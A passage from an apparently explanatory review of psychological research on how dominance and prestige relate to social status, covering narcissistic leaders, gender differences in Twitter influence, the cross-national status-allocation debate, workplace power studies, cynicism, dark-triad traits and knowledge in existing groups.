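The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the researchers suggest. In week 2, narcissists' higher prestige could explain some of their early success, but the effect was barely statistically significant. The evidence that dominance explained some of it was weaker still that week. It was clearer in week 4, but by then narcissists no longer had a reliable advantage as leaders. When the researchers analysed all 12 weeks together, neither dominance nor prestige explained how the groups' views of narcissists changed.

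The fall is also uncertain. With 96 students, a correlation of .20 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to .38, and one of −.07 could reflect anything from about −.27 to .13, so the ranges overlap. A 2016 study by some of the same researchers supports the fall, as it also found that groups rated narcissists well as leaders early on but not later. But the leaders in both studies could not pay or dismiss anyone, and a narcissist who impresses senior managers can keep his job even if his own team would remove him.

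### Men, women and retweets

Dominance may affect men's and women's influence differently. Kakkar (2024) examined this in *Achieving social influence across gender and time*, using almost 230,000 tweets. Dominance went with more influence for men and less for women, while prestige showed the opposite pattern.

In the study described in *Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), 99 men and 89 women rated their own dominance and prestige on the usual 17 statements and gave Kakkar their Twitter names. He measured influence by how often other people retweeted, or shared with their own followers, tweets that the participants had written themselves.

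Kakkar explains the results through gender stereotypes. If people expect men to be forceful and women to be cooperative, they may turn away from anyone who does the opposite. In line with this, people who gained influence were also mentioned, tagged and replied to more often, and this attention seemed to account for the differences between men and women.

The sex differences shrank over time. Dominance became less effective, even for men, and prestige became useful to both sexes. Perhaps people rely on stereotypes when they know little else about someone, and rely on them less after reading that person's tweets for a year.

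The large number of tweets helps to measure each person's influence, but it can't make up for having only 188 people when comparing how different kinds of men and women fare. Many of the tweets were presumably also older than the self-ratings, so a man whose jokes have been popular for years may describe himself as more forceful because of it.

It is also hard to frighten people on Twitter, because they can unfollow anyone who tries. A high dominance score in this study probably reflects a blunt or combative style more than an ability to punish anyone. Retweets are also a loose measure of influence, because people sometimes retweet something to mock it.

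The two larger face-to-face studies don't show the same gender difference. In the moon groups, dominance and prestige were linked to influence almost equally for men and women. Each group was all male or all female, so the study couldn't test whether men resent a forceful woman. But Redhead and colleagues followed mixed project groups, and the links between dominance, prestige and rank didn't differ substantially between men and women there either.

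The gender difference might be real but limited to strangers online, or it might be a chance result in a small sample. Until someone repeats the study, it is too early to advise women against being forceful or men against trying to earn respect. The finding that dominance becomes less useful over time is more credible because it matches the result of the narcissism study, where people met face to face and rated one another.

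## Do people grant status for benefits alone, or also for the power to harm?

People mostly give status to those who seem useful to others. Being able to hurt people adds a little to a man's status and perhaps nothing to a woman's. But the main evidence is about respect, and a frightening man can win a dispute over land or money without his neighbours' respect.

### Separating help from harm

*Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2020) poses the strongest challenge to the two-route model. It points out that much of what makes people frightening also makes them useful. A village's best fighter can steal a neighbour's goat, but he can also chase off raiders. If the villagers look up to him, it could be out of fear, gratitude or both.

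Durkee and colleagues asked separately about benefit generation (helping others) and cost infliction (harming them). They also separated ability from willingness, which the usual scales of dominance and prestige mix together. For example, a retired boxer may be able to hurt people but have no wish to, while a devoted volunteer may want to help but lack the skill.

They used these distinctions to compare the two-route model with the two older views of rank. Competence theories predict that only benefits raise status, conflict theories predict that only the power to harm does, and the two-route model predicts that both do, independently of each other.

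The status ratings came from 2,751 people in 14 nations, including Brazil, China, Eritrea, Estonia and Zimbabwe. Most were students, with an average age of about 23. They rated 240 behaviours, traits and events, such as being physically strong, being mean to others, doing charity work and being unreliable. For each, they judged how much it would raise or lower a man's "status and reputation" in the eyes of his peers, and then a woman's. The University of Texas at Austin's summary of the ratings, *Social Status Helped and Hindered by the Same Behaviors and Traits Worldwide*, lists intelligence and honesty among the qualities that people valued everywhere.

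Separately, 515 Americans judged what each item reveals about a person. The researchers excluded 90 for failing attention checks. Each of the other 425 answered the same question about each of the 240 items, with either a man or a woman in mind. The survey never mentioned status or rank, so participants were unlikely to guess its purpose.

The table shows the questions in shortened form and how strongly each judgement predicted status. Figures in italics have intervals that include zero.

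| Judgement | Question | Men's status | Women's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to benefit | Is this person likely to be an asset or a liability to those around them? | .38 | .60 |
| Willingness to benefit | Would they sacrifice their own welfare for others? | .43 | .28 |
| Ability to harm | Could they harm and punish their peers? | .11 | *.06* |
| Willingness to harm | Would they use aggression and intimidation to get their own way? | *.06* | *−.01* |

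Each figure is the difference in status, in standard deviations, between two items that are one standard deviation apart on that judgement and equal on the other three. For example, if one fact about a man suggests one standard deviation more power to harm than another, and the two are otherwise equal, they differ by only .11 standard deviations in status. The same difference in willingness to help corresponds to a difference of .43.

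Before this adjustment, the power to harm also went with higher status. This link mostly disappeared because items that suggested power to harm usually suggested usefulness too. Durkee and colleagues conclude that people don't reliably gain status by harming others unless they also seem to benefit them, and that the two-route model may need revision.

They report that the four judgements explain 90 per cent of the differences in status. Their critics later estimated that the judgements themselves explain about 82 per cent, and that the rest comes from allowances for particular items and countries. Both percentages apply to averaged ratings of items, and predicting a real person's status would be much harder.

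The wording of the question about ability to benefit also made a strong link with reputation likely. Judging whether someone is an asset or a liability is close to judging whether people would think well of them. "Liability" also covers causing problems for others, so the question partly measures harm.

Only Americans judged what the items reveal, but their judgements predicted status ratings well across the 14 nations. Durkee and colleagues accept that they may have missed local differences. For example, conformity may seem useful in one country and nonconformity in another.

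### Did overlapping judgements hide the effect of harm?

In their 2021 letter *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, Cheng, Tracy and Henrich object that the four judgements overlap too much to separate. Several of them correlated at .80 or more, so it is hard to tell which ones account for a person's status.

A common measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor. It would be 1 if a judgement had no overlap with the others, and the highest value here was 5.76. The share of that judgement's variation that the other three account for is:

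1 − 1/5.76 = .83

Only 17 per cent is left for estimating the judgement's separate effect. In an ordinary regression, this would make the margin of error 2.4 times (√5.76) as wide as with no overlap.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the overlap by combining ability and willingness into one score for benefits and one for harm, and by running analyses with ability alone and with willingness alone.

| Analysis | Benefits, men | Harm, men | Benefits, women | Harm, women |
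|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and willingness combined | .78 | .18 | .87 | *.04* |
| Ability only | .74 | .26 | .78 | .14 |
| Willingness only | .79 | .13 | .76 | .14 |

They conclude that the power to harm also contributes to status, though less than benefits do. The evidence is convincing for men, but the result for women depends on the analysis, and the combined score gives an effect that could be zero.

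The letter also claims that the overlap made harm look at least four times less important than it is, which is hard to reconcile with the original figures. The two harm figures for men, .11 and .06, add up to .17, almost the same as the .18 in the combined analysis. For women, they add up to .05, compared with .04. The overlap made it difficult to tell how much ability and willingness to harm each contributed, but it barely changed their total.

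Some of the larger figures in the table may be too high because the analyses behind them leave out useful information. The ability-only analysis, for instance, omits willingness to help. If items that suggest power also suggest generosity, its estimate for power will include some of the effect of generosity.

*Status foundations*, an extended reply by Durkee's team, reports further analyses in which benefits again mattered more than the power to harm. Their critics had already accepted this, but the two sides still disagree about whether harm matters enough to count as a separate route to status. For men, the combined effect of harm is about a quarter the size of the effect of benefits, which is still too large to dismiss.

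### Respect and getting one's way

The wording of the status question is a bigger problem. Chen Zeng and colleagues argue that dominance makes people act against their own wishes, so a question about someone's standing in others' eyes can easily miss it. They report that in follow-up studies, the descriptions of status made people think of prestige. The translations often made this worse by using synonyms for "reputation" and sometimes a word for "prestige" itself.

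Tenants whose landlord evicts anyone who complains would tell a researcher that the evictions don't improve his reputation. But they would still pay on time and keep quiet about the damp. Their answer would be accurate about how much they respect him but misleading about who gets their way in the building.

This objection is largely right. The ratings are good evidence about respect but much weaker evidence about social rank, which people can also hold through fear. But the objection also narrows the case for dominance. If the landlord's tenants obey him but think less of him, he has gained control over them rather than status in their eyes.

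In a longer online version of the letter, Cheng and colleagues add that people's beliefs about what earns status don't show how anyone gains rank. An office worker may believe that honesty gets people promoted, even though the last three promotions went to people who took credit for others' work. The participants in the 14 nations were also judging isolated facts about imaginary people, who could not hurt them.

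Harm and benefit seem to combine differently in real reputations than in the items on the list. The American judgements of the two overlapped heavily, whereas dominance and prestige are nearly unrelated in many face-to-face groups. This may be partly because the list includes failings such as unreliability, which make someone seem both less useful and less formidable. Students in a fairly competent group differ less in such failings.

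Beliefs are more useful as evidence about respect. If most people think less of someone for being cruel, cruelty has lowered that person's status. Durkee and colleagues also point out that their result matches research in which dominance lost its advantage over time. However, Chen Zeng and colleagues describe a study by McClanahan and colleagues of more than 350 business students, in which students whose teams initially rated them as dominant had gained influence a month later. Face-to-face evidence therefore doesn't clearly support Durkee's conclusion either.

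### When harm is useful

*Status foundations* distinguishes simply harming people from harming some people in a way that benefits others. For example, a foreman might help most of his crew by docking the pay of a worker who leaves the heavy lifting to everyone else. A foreman who docks the pay of anyone who disagrees with him can also frighten people, but he doesn't help most of the crew.

Durkee and colleagues think this explains why dominance sometimes correlates with status. A typical statement on the dominance scale, that someone tries to control others rather than let them control him, could describe either foreman. They also cite evidence that people give strong men higher status because they expect those men to handle conflicts in ways that help the group. Harming outsiders could also raise someone's status if his coalition shares the gains among its members.

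The distinction is useful, but it could make the competence theory impossible to refute. Almost every feared leader benefits someone. A gangster who takes money from shopkeepers may protect them from other gangsters, and he probably pays his own men well. If any benefit to anyone counts, no case of successful intimidation can show that the power to harm earns status by itself. Researchers need to ask the people who defer whether they are better off, since the gangster's men and the shopkeepers will give different answers.

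Dominance can also involve control over benefits, which Chen Zeng and colleagues include in their definition because someone can threaten to take a benefit away. A manager who gives the best shifts to people who agree with her helps them, but they may still be afraid to argue with her. In one study they cite, dominance was associated with pleasing people as well as coercing them. A person can therefore look helpful while building the means to threaten others.

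For this reason, they think knowledge and skills distinguish prestige from dominance more clearly than benefits in general do. An apprentice who has learned to fit a window keeps that skill even if the carpenter becomes angry with him. But she could refuse to teach him more, so the difference is one of degree.

### Virtue, competence and fear at work

In *How Virtue, Competence, and Dominance Conjointly Shape Status Attainment at Work*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should separate virtue from competence instead of combining them as prestige. They suggest that people may see Steve Jobs as highly competent and dominant but not especially virtuous, whereas Warren Buffett seems competent and virtuous but not very dominant.

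In two surveys, 537 and 988 American workers each chose a coworker and rated that person's virtue, competence and dominance from 1 to 7. For virtue, they rated, for example, whether thinking of the coworker made them feel there was still some goodness in the world. For competence, they rated their respect for the coworker's skills, and the dominance items included "I am afraid of him/her". They also rated how much status the coworker had.

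Competence had the strongest link with status. Among coworkers who were equal on the other two qualities, an extra point of competence went with .77 more points of status in the first survey and .68 in the second. An extra point of dominance went with .33 and .29 more points, and an extra point of virtue with .14 and .18. Unlike in the 14-nation ratings, being frightening was clearly linked to status even after the researchers accounted for more admirable qualities.

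Bai and colleagues then used latent profile analysis, a method that sorts people into groups with similar combinations of scores. The second survey produced eight groups, which the researchers named themselves:

| Group | Share of coworkers | Virtue | Competence | Dominance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humble champions | 41.7% | 6.06 | 6.37 | 2.24 | 6.42 |
| Triple achievers | 3.1% | 6.00 | 6.29 | 4.93 | 6.16 |
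| Balanced contributors | 32.1% | 4.76 | 5.64 | 2.16 | 5.20 |
| Unscrupulous bullies | 2.2% | 2.44 | 4.87 | 4.93 | 5.03 |
| Forceful underperformers | 8.0% | 4.53 | 5.28 | 4.21 | 4.65 |
| Pragmatic egoists | 4.8% | 2.88 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.64 |
| Modest followers | 5.2% | 3.96 | 4.03 | 2.73 | 3.72 |
| Tempered free-riders | 2.9% | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 2.97 |

Humble champions and triple achievers are almost equal in virtue and competence, but triple achievers are much more dominant. Triple achievers have about 0.3 points less status than humble champions, whereas they would have about 0.7 points more if dominance helped everyone equally. So dominance doesn't seem to raise the status of colleagues who are already virtuous and competent.

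Dominance may help people gain status when others find less to admire in them. The bullies scored lower than the egoists on both virtue and competence but had slightly more status. That difference is uncertain, partly because only about 22 of the 988 coworkers were bullies. In the first survey, the bullies were much more competent and had more status than the triple achievers, so their ranking isn't stable.

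The egoists also show why it can be useful to separate virtue from competence, since a single prestige score would not reveal which quality they lacked. They were almost as competent as the balanced contributors and about as dominant, but much less virtuous, and they had about half a point less status.

The humble champions' success may partly reflect friendship. Each worker chose which coworker to describe and made every rating, so someone describing a friend might give high scores for virtue, competence and status and a low score for fear. People may also assume that a high-status coworker is competent.

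To test cause and effect, Bai and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, with 792 and 785 people, that varied the virtue, competence and dominance of characters in hypothetical workplace scenarios. The results supported the survey finding that some combinations of these traits earn more status than others. The second experiment used gender-neutral descriptions and included a comparison with real workplaces. The experiments make it less likely that the survey results come only from friendship or from people crediting successful coworkers with good qualities. But reading about a bully is much less frightening than working for one, so the experiments can't show how often people would give in to a real bully.

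### Strong men and feared leaders

Research among the Tsimane' by Chris von Rueden and colleagues comes closer to separating respect from getting one's way. According to Chen Zeng and her co-authors, this research found that physically formidable men had more social support and were more likely to win fights and get their way in disputes. But their strength did not bring them more respect.

The two-route model predicts this result, which a survey about reputation would miss. Still, it doesn't prove that people yielded to these men only out of fear. Their supporters may have helped them win disputes, and may have backed them because a strong ally is useful. Strength can also make someone a better hunter.

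Coercion also appears often in descriptions of leaders. In 2020, Garfield, Syme and Hagen analysed ethnographic records from 59 non-industrial populations. Chen Zeng and colleagues report that descriptions of leadership included terms for coercive authority in 59 per cent of these societies, which makes it hard to treat coercion as a rare exception. But the figure doesn't show how often leaders gained their position through coercion. A chief may have gained the power to punish people after becoming chief, and an ethnographer who mentions his punishments may also describe him as wise and generous.

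Among the Chabu, former hunter-gatherers in Ethiopia, dominant people were more likely to be leaders, especially if they were men. The stronger link among men fits the weak results for women in the 14-nation ratings. Men and women also differed in the moon groups, where women tended to dislike other women who seemed dominant (−.24) but men did not dislike dominant men (.08).

Men who can frighten others also seem to have more children, at least in small-scale societies. Chen Zeng and colleagues combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found that men's number of surviving children was related to both physical formidability (.18) and hunting ability (.30). They used these qualities as rough signs of dominance and prestige. The estimates were imprecise, and because the researchers analysed the two qualities separately, strong men may owe some of their advantage to being better hunters.

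Rank of any kind matters less for reproduction in humans than in other primates. Durkee and colleagues cite an estimate that rank predicts male reproductive success about 15 times more strongly in other primates than in traditional human societies. They think coalitions against bullies helped weaken this link in humans.

Chen Zeng and colleagues expect dominance to work better in small-scale societies than in large ones because people have fewer chances to leave. But they argue that marriages, gift exchange and shared rituals allow mobile hunter-gatherers to move between groups fairly freely. The size of a society may therefore matter less than whether a person has somewhere else to go. A hunter with relatives in other camps can get away from a violent neighbour more easily than a farmer who depends on one plot of land.

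### What would prove either side wrong?

Usefulness was the strongest predictor of status in the 14-nation ratings, and competence was the strongest in both workplace surveys. These results are already strong evidence against the pure conflict theory, which predicts that usefulness adds nothing to status.

The competence theory would be wrong about social rank if people reliably gained and kept control over decisions or resources by becoming more dangerous, without seeming any more useful to the people who deferred to them. An incompetent leader would not refute it, because the theory allows people to gain status by appearing more valuable than they are. Researchers would have to ask followers privately what they thought they were getting from the leader.

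The two-route model would be wrong if the power to harm made no difference to which of several equally useful people got their way, even where the threats were real and nobody could easily leave. Finding no effect in a student discussion group would be only weak evidence against the model. But its supporters would also need to say in advance where dominance should work, since otherwise they could blame every failure on the setting.

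A construction firm could test the two theories fairly by choosing half of its foremen at random and removing their power to dock pay. Researchers would first ask the crews privately whether they wanted their foreman to have that power. They would then record whose plans the crews followed and who got the best tools, and ask separately whom the crews respected. If foremen lost influence even in crews that had never wanted them to have the power, that would be evidence against the competence theory. It would be evidence against the two-route model if crews had feared the power but deferred just as much without it.

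## Who rises in workplaces and politics?

Selfish and combative people gain about as much power at work as kind and generous people. Outgoing people gain more than quiet ones, and employees in senior posts tend to be keen to lead. It is less clear whether the same is true of politicians.

In a career, unlike in a student group, an institution assigns much of the power. A project group decides for itself whose advice to follow, but a hospital can put someone in charge of forty nurses who have never met her. She may have been promoted because she impressed three senior managers, and the nurses must follow her rota whether or not they respect her.

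### Fourteen years after university

Power may make people nasty, so a survey of unpleasant bosses can't show whether their nastiness helped them rise. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *People with disagreeable personalities*. They took personality questionnaires that people had filled in as students and measured how much power the same people had an average of 14 years later.

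The first study followed 457 former students of three American universities. In 2018, they reported how much they influenced decisions at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and how high they ranked in their organisation. The researchers combined the answers into one power score.

Disagreeableness made almost no difference to how much power people had. People who had been one standard deviation more disagreeable than average as students had only .05 standard deviations more power, with a plausible range of −.04 to .14. The figure for extraversion was .25. Moderately disagreeable people had no more power than very nice or very nasty ones, and disagreeableness was no more useful to men than to women, or in harsh workplaces than in friendly ones.

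In a second study, 540 coworkers helped rate the power of 214 other former students. The result was almost the same, at .02 for disagreeableness and .24 for extraversion. Participants supplied the coworkers' email addresses, so a bully could have left out the people he had treated worst. But those people might well have agreed that he was powerful, so this is a bigger problem for the ratings of his behaviour than of his power.

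### Why aggression didn't pay off overall

The second study also measured four kinds of behaviour at work. The table shows how each correlated with power and with the personality people had reported as students. Correlations in italics could be due to chance.

| Behaviour | Example | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-aggressive | Intimidates others | .21 | .22 | .14 |
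| Political | Builds alliances with influential people | .49 | *−.09* | .37 |
| Communal | Cares about others' wellbeing | .36 | −.23 | .21 |
| Competent | Is highly effective at the job | .45 | *−.11* | .28 |

All four kinds of behaviour were linked to power, intimidation most weakly. If scores follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people who seemed more competent than average also had above-average power, compared with about 57 of every 100 who seemed more aggressive than average.

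Disagreeable people were more aggressive and less caring. Anderson and colleagues estimated that their aggression raised their power by .11 standard deviations and that their lack of care lowered it by .16, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, a sales manager might win arguments by shouting but find that nobody warns her when a big client is about to leave.

These estimates imply that aggression is more useful than its correlation of .21 suggests. Disagreeableness correlated at only .22 with aggression, so for that link to add .11 to power, aggression itself must have a fairly strong effect:

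.114 ÷ .22 = .52

Among people who were equally caring and equally disagreeable, one standard deviation more aggression was associated with about half a standard deviation more power. The ordinary correlation between aggression and power is lower because aggressive people tend to care less about others, which reduces their power. So the people who gain the most power may be those who can both frighten colleagues and look after them, like the children who combined coercive and prosocial strategies.

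Extraverts showed more of all four kinds of behaviour. About 70 per cent of their advantage came through political, communal and competent behaviour, and about 9 per cent through aggressive behaviour. This supports the idea that people mostly rise by being useful, although building alliances with influential people may be more useful to the person who builds them than to anyone else.

The researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, which weakens this explanation. We know that personality came before power, but we don't know whether the behaviour did. A man may, for example, start to intimidate people only after he gets a department to run.

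Anderson and colleagues suggest that nasty bosses may have become nasty after they gained power, but their results don't support this very well. When they measured personality again in 2018, disagreeableness was still unrelated to power. If power had made these people much more disagreeable, the powerful ones should have scored higher by then.

### Cynics who want power

Cynics believe that self-interest is behind everything people do, even apparent kindness. This gives them a reason to want power, since a boss is harder to take advantage of than a trainee. In *Cynical people desire power but rarely acquire it*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Ren (2024) studied whether cynics want power and whether they get it.

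Among 688 Dutch students, those who were more cynical wanted power more (.24). Among 397 adults, most of them employed, cynicism was not reliably linked to wanting power in general (.08). It was linked to wanting dominance (.30), but not to wanting prestige (.07) or leadership (−.08).

Stavrova and colleagues conclude that cynics want power mostly to stop others from exploiting them. Among the students, cynicism did correlate more strongly with fear of exploitation (.49) than with willingness to exploit others (.35). However, fearful students were only slightly keener on power than others (.20), whereas students who were willing to exploit people were considerably keener (.39). We can use these correlations to split the link between cynicism and wanting power into three parts:

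.24 = .06 (fear of exploitation) + .12 (willingness to exploit) + .06 (neither)

Cynics' willingness to exploit others accounts for about twice as much of their desire for power as their worry that others will exploit them does.

To find out whether cynics become leaders, the researchers put 173 students into small online groups for half an hour. The students introduced themselves, thought of uses for a glass bottle and did a moon-landing exercise like the one Cheng and colleagues used. Each student then named another member as the group's leader. The least cynical quarter received 1.26 nominations on average, about 1.8 times the 0.71 received by the most cynical quarter. The article's discussion incorrectly gives the difference as threefold.

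The last study used a large national survey in Germany, which measured cynicism in 2008 and asked people every two years whether they supervised anyone at work. It covered about 9,100 employees. Of the 6,179 who were not supervisors in 2007, 1,208 (19.5 per cent) became supervisors over the next ten years.

More cynical employees were very slightly less likely to do so. According to the article, one standard deviation more cynicism was associated with a 1 per cent lower probability. A 19.5 per cent chance would fall to 19.3 per cent if that means 1 per cent of the original chance, or to 18.5 per cent if it means one percentage point.

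Cynicism is less important than Stavrova and colleagues suggest when they defend the size of this effect. They point out that being a woman or having a migrant background lowered the chance by about as much. But their analysis held part-time work, overtime and years of experience constant, so it left out much of what may hold women back. Before those adjustments, being a man correlated at .20 with being a supervisor, compared with −.06 for cynicism.

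It is also unclear why cynics do slightly worse. The researchers suspect that cynics' taste for dominance puts people off, but they didn't test this. Some employees may have become cynical because their managers had passed them over several times before the survey, and the same managers may have kept doing so.

In the German results, agreeable employees were very slightly less likely than others to become supervisors, by about the same amount as cynical ones. A supervisor may need to trust people enough to delegate but still be willing to refuse a request for leave.

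### Wanting to lead

The leadership motive is the motive most closely linked to rank at work. Suessenbach and colleagues studied it in 278 American and 550 British employees, who included sales assistants, lecturers, accountants and soldiers. They measured rank with 11 yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone reported to the person and whether those people had staff of their own.

Wanting to lead correlated with rank at .28 in the American sample and .47 in the British one. Among people with similar levels of desire for dominance and for prestige, those whose desire to lead was one standard deviation stronger gave about 35 per cent more "yes" answers in the United States and 48 per cent more in Britain. Wanting dominance or prestige made no reliable difference in either country once the researchers accounted for the desire to lead.

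This seems to suggest that organisations promote people who want responsibility over those who want to be feared or admired. But the employees answered all the questions at about the same time, so some managers may have discovered that they liked responsibility only after they were promoted. A nurse who never wanted to run a ward might take over when a colleague falls ill, find that she is good at it and later say that she relishes leading.

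The questionnaire makes this problem worse, because some of its six leadership items measure more than a wish to lead. Stavrova and colleagues dropped three of them for that reason. If those three partly measure whether someone already leads, the full scale will correlate with rank even if motives have no effect on promotion.

The link between wanting to lead and having a high rank was stronger among women, especially in the American sample. Women wanted to lead about as much as men but held lower ranks. Suessenbach and colleagues think women may need more determination to reach the same position because employers hold them to stricter standards. If so, wanting to lead matters partly because of obstacles employers have created, and a fairer company might promote women who were less driven.

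### Narcissists and psychopaths

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis combining the results of many earlier studies, found that narcissists are more likely than others to become leaders, and that their extraversion can explain this. Extraversion may also be why narcissism helps people rise when disagreeableness does not, since narcissists usually speak up, while cold, quarrelsome people can be very quiet.

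Supervisors, colleagues and subordinates rated narcissistic leaders as no more effective than other leaders, though the narcissists rated themselves higher. Leaders with a moderate level of narcissism did best. A head teacher, for example, might need some vanity to stand up in front of 1,200 pupils, but too much might stop them from listening to complaints.

Experience may not protect organisations from choosing leaders badly. Grijalva and colleagues describe a study in which managers held a discussion without an appointed leader. Narcissists stood out as leaders even to expert observers with at least 20 hours of training in rating people. Job interviews and assessment days give employers a similarly short look at a candidate, so they probably favour narcissists too.

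Narcissists' faults may harm their careers later. The Center for Creative Leadership, an American organisation that trains managers, listed ten main reasons why managers' careers fail, including bullying, arrogance, betraying trust and being too ambitious. The list wasn't about narcissists specifically, but it clearly overlaps with narcissistic traits.

The evidence on psychopathy is similar. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 studies. According to Medical Xpress (2018), it found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but Credé said there was "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

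In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the same researchers say the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They are more worried that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders. Women are penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways, so the same ruthlessness may help a man's career and damage a woman's.

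People with these traits also tend to do their jobs worse. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined results from 245 samples, with almost 44,000 people in total, and found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy went with poorer job performance. If organisations promoted people purely for being useful, psychopathic tendencies should therefore be a disadvantage, yet they seem to be a slight advantage.

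Holding a senior post is therefore weak evidence that someone is useful. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people ended up with as much power as others. The researchers point out that disagreeable people should have ended up with less if, as some theories of hierarchy predict, groups put the people who serve them best at the top and those who do harm at the bottom.

### Does ability help people rise?

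Seeming competent correlated with power at .45 in the second Anderson study. But the coworkers who judged whether someone was highly effective also knew that person's rank. A dull regional director may look effective because his staff write good reports for him.

Grades don't have this problem because lecturers awarded them years earlier. The researchers obtained university grades for 317 people in the first Anderson study, but they did not predict power. The estimate was slightly negative (−.10), with a plausible range of −.21 to .01.

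Anderson and colleagues warn that their participants had all attended selective universities and so differed less in ability than the general population, which would weaken any link between grades and power. If grades correlated at .30 with power in the general population, and ability varied only half as much among these participants, their correlation would be about .16. This is still well above the range of correlations they measured, so the narrow sample alone probably doesn't explain why grades made no difference.

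The better explanation may be that grades don't measure the abilities that help people rise at work. Grades correlated at only .27 with scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, and neither is a good measure of whether someone can calm an angry customer or notice that a project is about to fail. Good students may also prefer careers that give them little power over others, such as research in mathematics.

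In the German survey, which covers a much wider range of people, education did help. One standard deviation more schooling (a little under three years) had roughly twice the effect of cynicism. Conscientiousness had a similar effect to schooling, and overtime had about twice the effect of either. All these effects are small, and the effect of education may partly reflect qualifications rather than skill.

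Ability may also affect who is considered for a promotion much more than who gets it. A hospital, for example, usually chooses its head of surgery from among its surgeons, all of whom have passed years of difficult exams.

### What averages can miss

A trait can make no difference on average and still help a few people a great deal. Anderson and colleagues therefore go further than their evidence allows when they suggest that being disagreeable didn't help nasty chief executives and politicians gain power.

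The researchers tested for differences in average power, which would not reveal whether disagreeable people are more likely to end up at the extremes. Suppose disagreeable people have the same average power as everyone else, but the standard deviation of their power is 20 per cent larger. More of them would be dismissed, and more would reach the very top. About 6 in 1,000 disagreeable people would have power more than three ordinary standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1 in 1,000 other people.

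Rare traits are even easier to miss. Imagine a company with 10,000 employees, of whom 100 are truly ruthless. One in every 100 ordinary employees becomes an executive, and ruthless employees have twice that chance:

| | Employees | Become executives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 99 |
| Ruthless | 100 | 2 |

Ruthlessness doubles a person's chance of becoming an executive, but the correlation between the two is only .01, too small for any of these studies to detect reliably. Only 2 of the 101 executives are ruthless, so Credé can be right that few executives are psychopaths even if psychopathy helps people become executives. Either of those two could still do a lot of damage if they ran the company.

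The career studies also leave out some of the people who have the most power. The first Anderson study excluded the self-employed and anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees, which rules out many founders. The German survey counts anyone who supervises other people. Over a third of the employees did, most of whom presumably ran a shift or a small team. We can't learn much from surveys like these about dictators, who may have taken power by force and are unlikely to take part.

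Studying famous founders and rulers would create the opposite problem, because it would leave out people who failed. A bully whose best engineers resigned in the first year and whose company then collapsed rarely gets a biography. So even if nine of ten celebrated founders were bullies, that wouldn't show that bullying helped them succeed. Researchers would need to know how many bullies and how many kind people started companies, and what share of each group succeeded.

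### From offices to elections

ThinkND's *A More Positive Path to Power* summarises the biographer Robert Caro's view that the former American president Lyndon Johnson rose because of an unquenchable thirst for domination. ThinkND contrasts this with the workplace results of Anderson and colleagues, but the two don't conflict. Johnson is one man, and Caro chose to write about him because he reached the top. To judge whether being domineering helps politicians rise, we would also need to know about the equally domineering young politicians who lost their first election.

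Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly show whether disagreeable people gain power in electoral politics, where power works differently. He expects some similarity, because politicians need allies and toxic behaviour makes allies harder to keep. That seems right for a politician who needs colleagues' votes to pass a law or win a party's leadership.

Unlike colleagues, most voters never work with a candidate, and they see little more of him than students see of a new teammate in the first week of a group project. The early charm that narcissists seem to lose in small groups could therefore last for years with the public. A senator who screams at his staff may seem confident and funny to voters who only see him on television.

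Voters may also want someone who frightens the other side. A bullying accountant mostly hurts people in his own office, who can stop helping him, whereas a bullying politician can direct most of his aggression at an opposing party or a foreign government. His supporters may see this as something he does for them. At work, losses from poor relationships cancelled out the gains from aggression. Those losses might be much smaller for a politician, unless he needs help from someone he has insulted.

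## When does seeking rank make a person useful?

Ambitious people are most useful to a group when the other members can tell who contributes and can stop anyone who tries to coerce them. In a kitchen like that, a cook who wants to become head chef has to cook well and treat the rest of the staff decently. But if the owner never tastes the food, the cook may get the job by talking well. If the other cooks can't complain or leave, she may get it by bullying them into covering for her mistakes.

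According to *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders*, competition for rank gives people a reason to work for the group only as long as rank depends on behaviour that serves the group.

### Do groups know who knows most?

In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, Brand and Mesoudi (2019) tested whether prestige goes to people who know more. They recruited five members from each of 30 existing groups in Cornwall, England, including chess clubs, bands, sports clubs and businesses. The participants' average age was 46, and most of them knew one another well.

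Each person first answered 40 two-choice quiz questions alone, such as whether a camel weighs 48 or 480 kilograms. The average score was 28.6, while guessing every answer would give about 20. Each group of five then had ten minutes to agree on a joint answer to every question. Finally, the members voted secretly for one of them to answer eight bonus questions alone. There was a £500 prize for the best group on the main quiz and another for the best group on the bonus questions, so voters had a good reason to pick whoever knew most.

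The members rated one another before they learned who had won the vote. As in the moon groups, people who seemed influential in the discussion got higher ratings for both prestige and dominance. But people with higher quiz scores didn't get higher prestige ratings. The estimated effect was slightly negative (−0.09, with a plausible range of −0.19 to 0.01), and the estimate for dominance was similar (−0.11).

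The votes followed knowledge much more closely. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the quiz, or about four more questions right, roughly doubled the odds that the others would nominate a person. Nobody had seen anyone else's score, so the members must have worked out who knew the answers from ten minutes of discussion. Prestige made no reliable difference to the vote.

The paper's full title calls the hierarchies "unrelated to task-specific knowledge", which is too strong because Brand and Mesoudi compared people who were equally influential and equally likeable. If a woman gains influence and respect by knowing most of the answers and winning the arguments about them, comparing her only with equally influential people leaves out the respect she earned this way. The result for the vote is more secure, because prestige ratings alone predicted the nominations no better than using no ratings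 at all.

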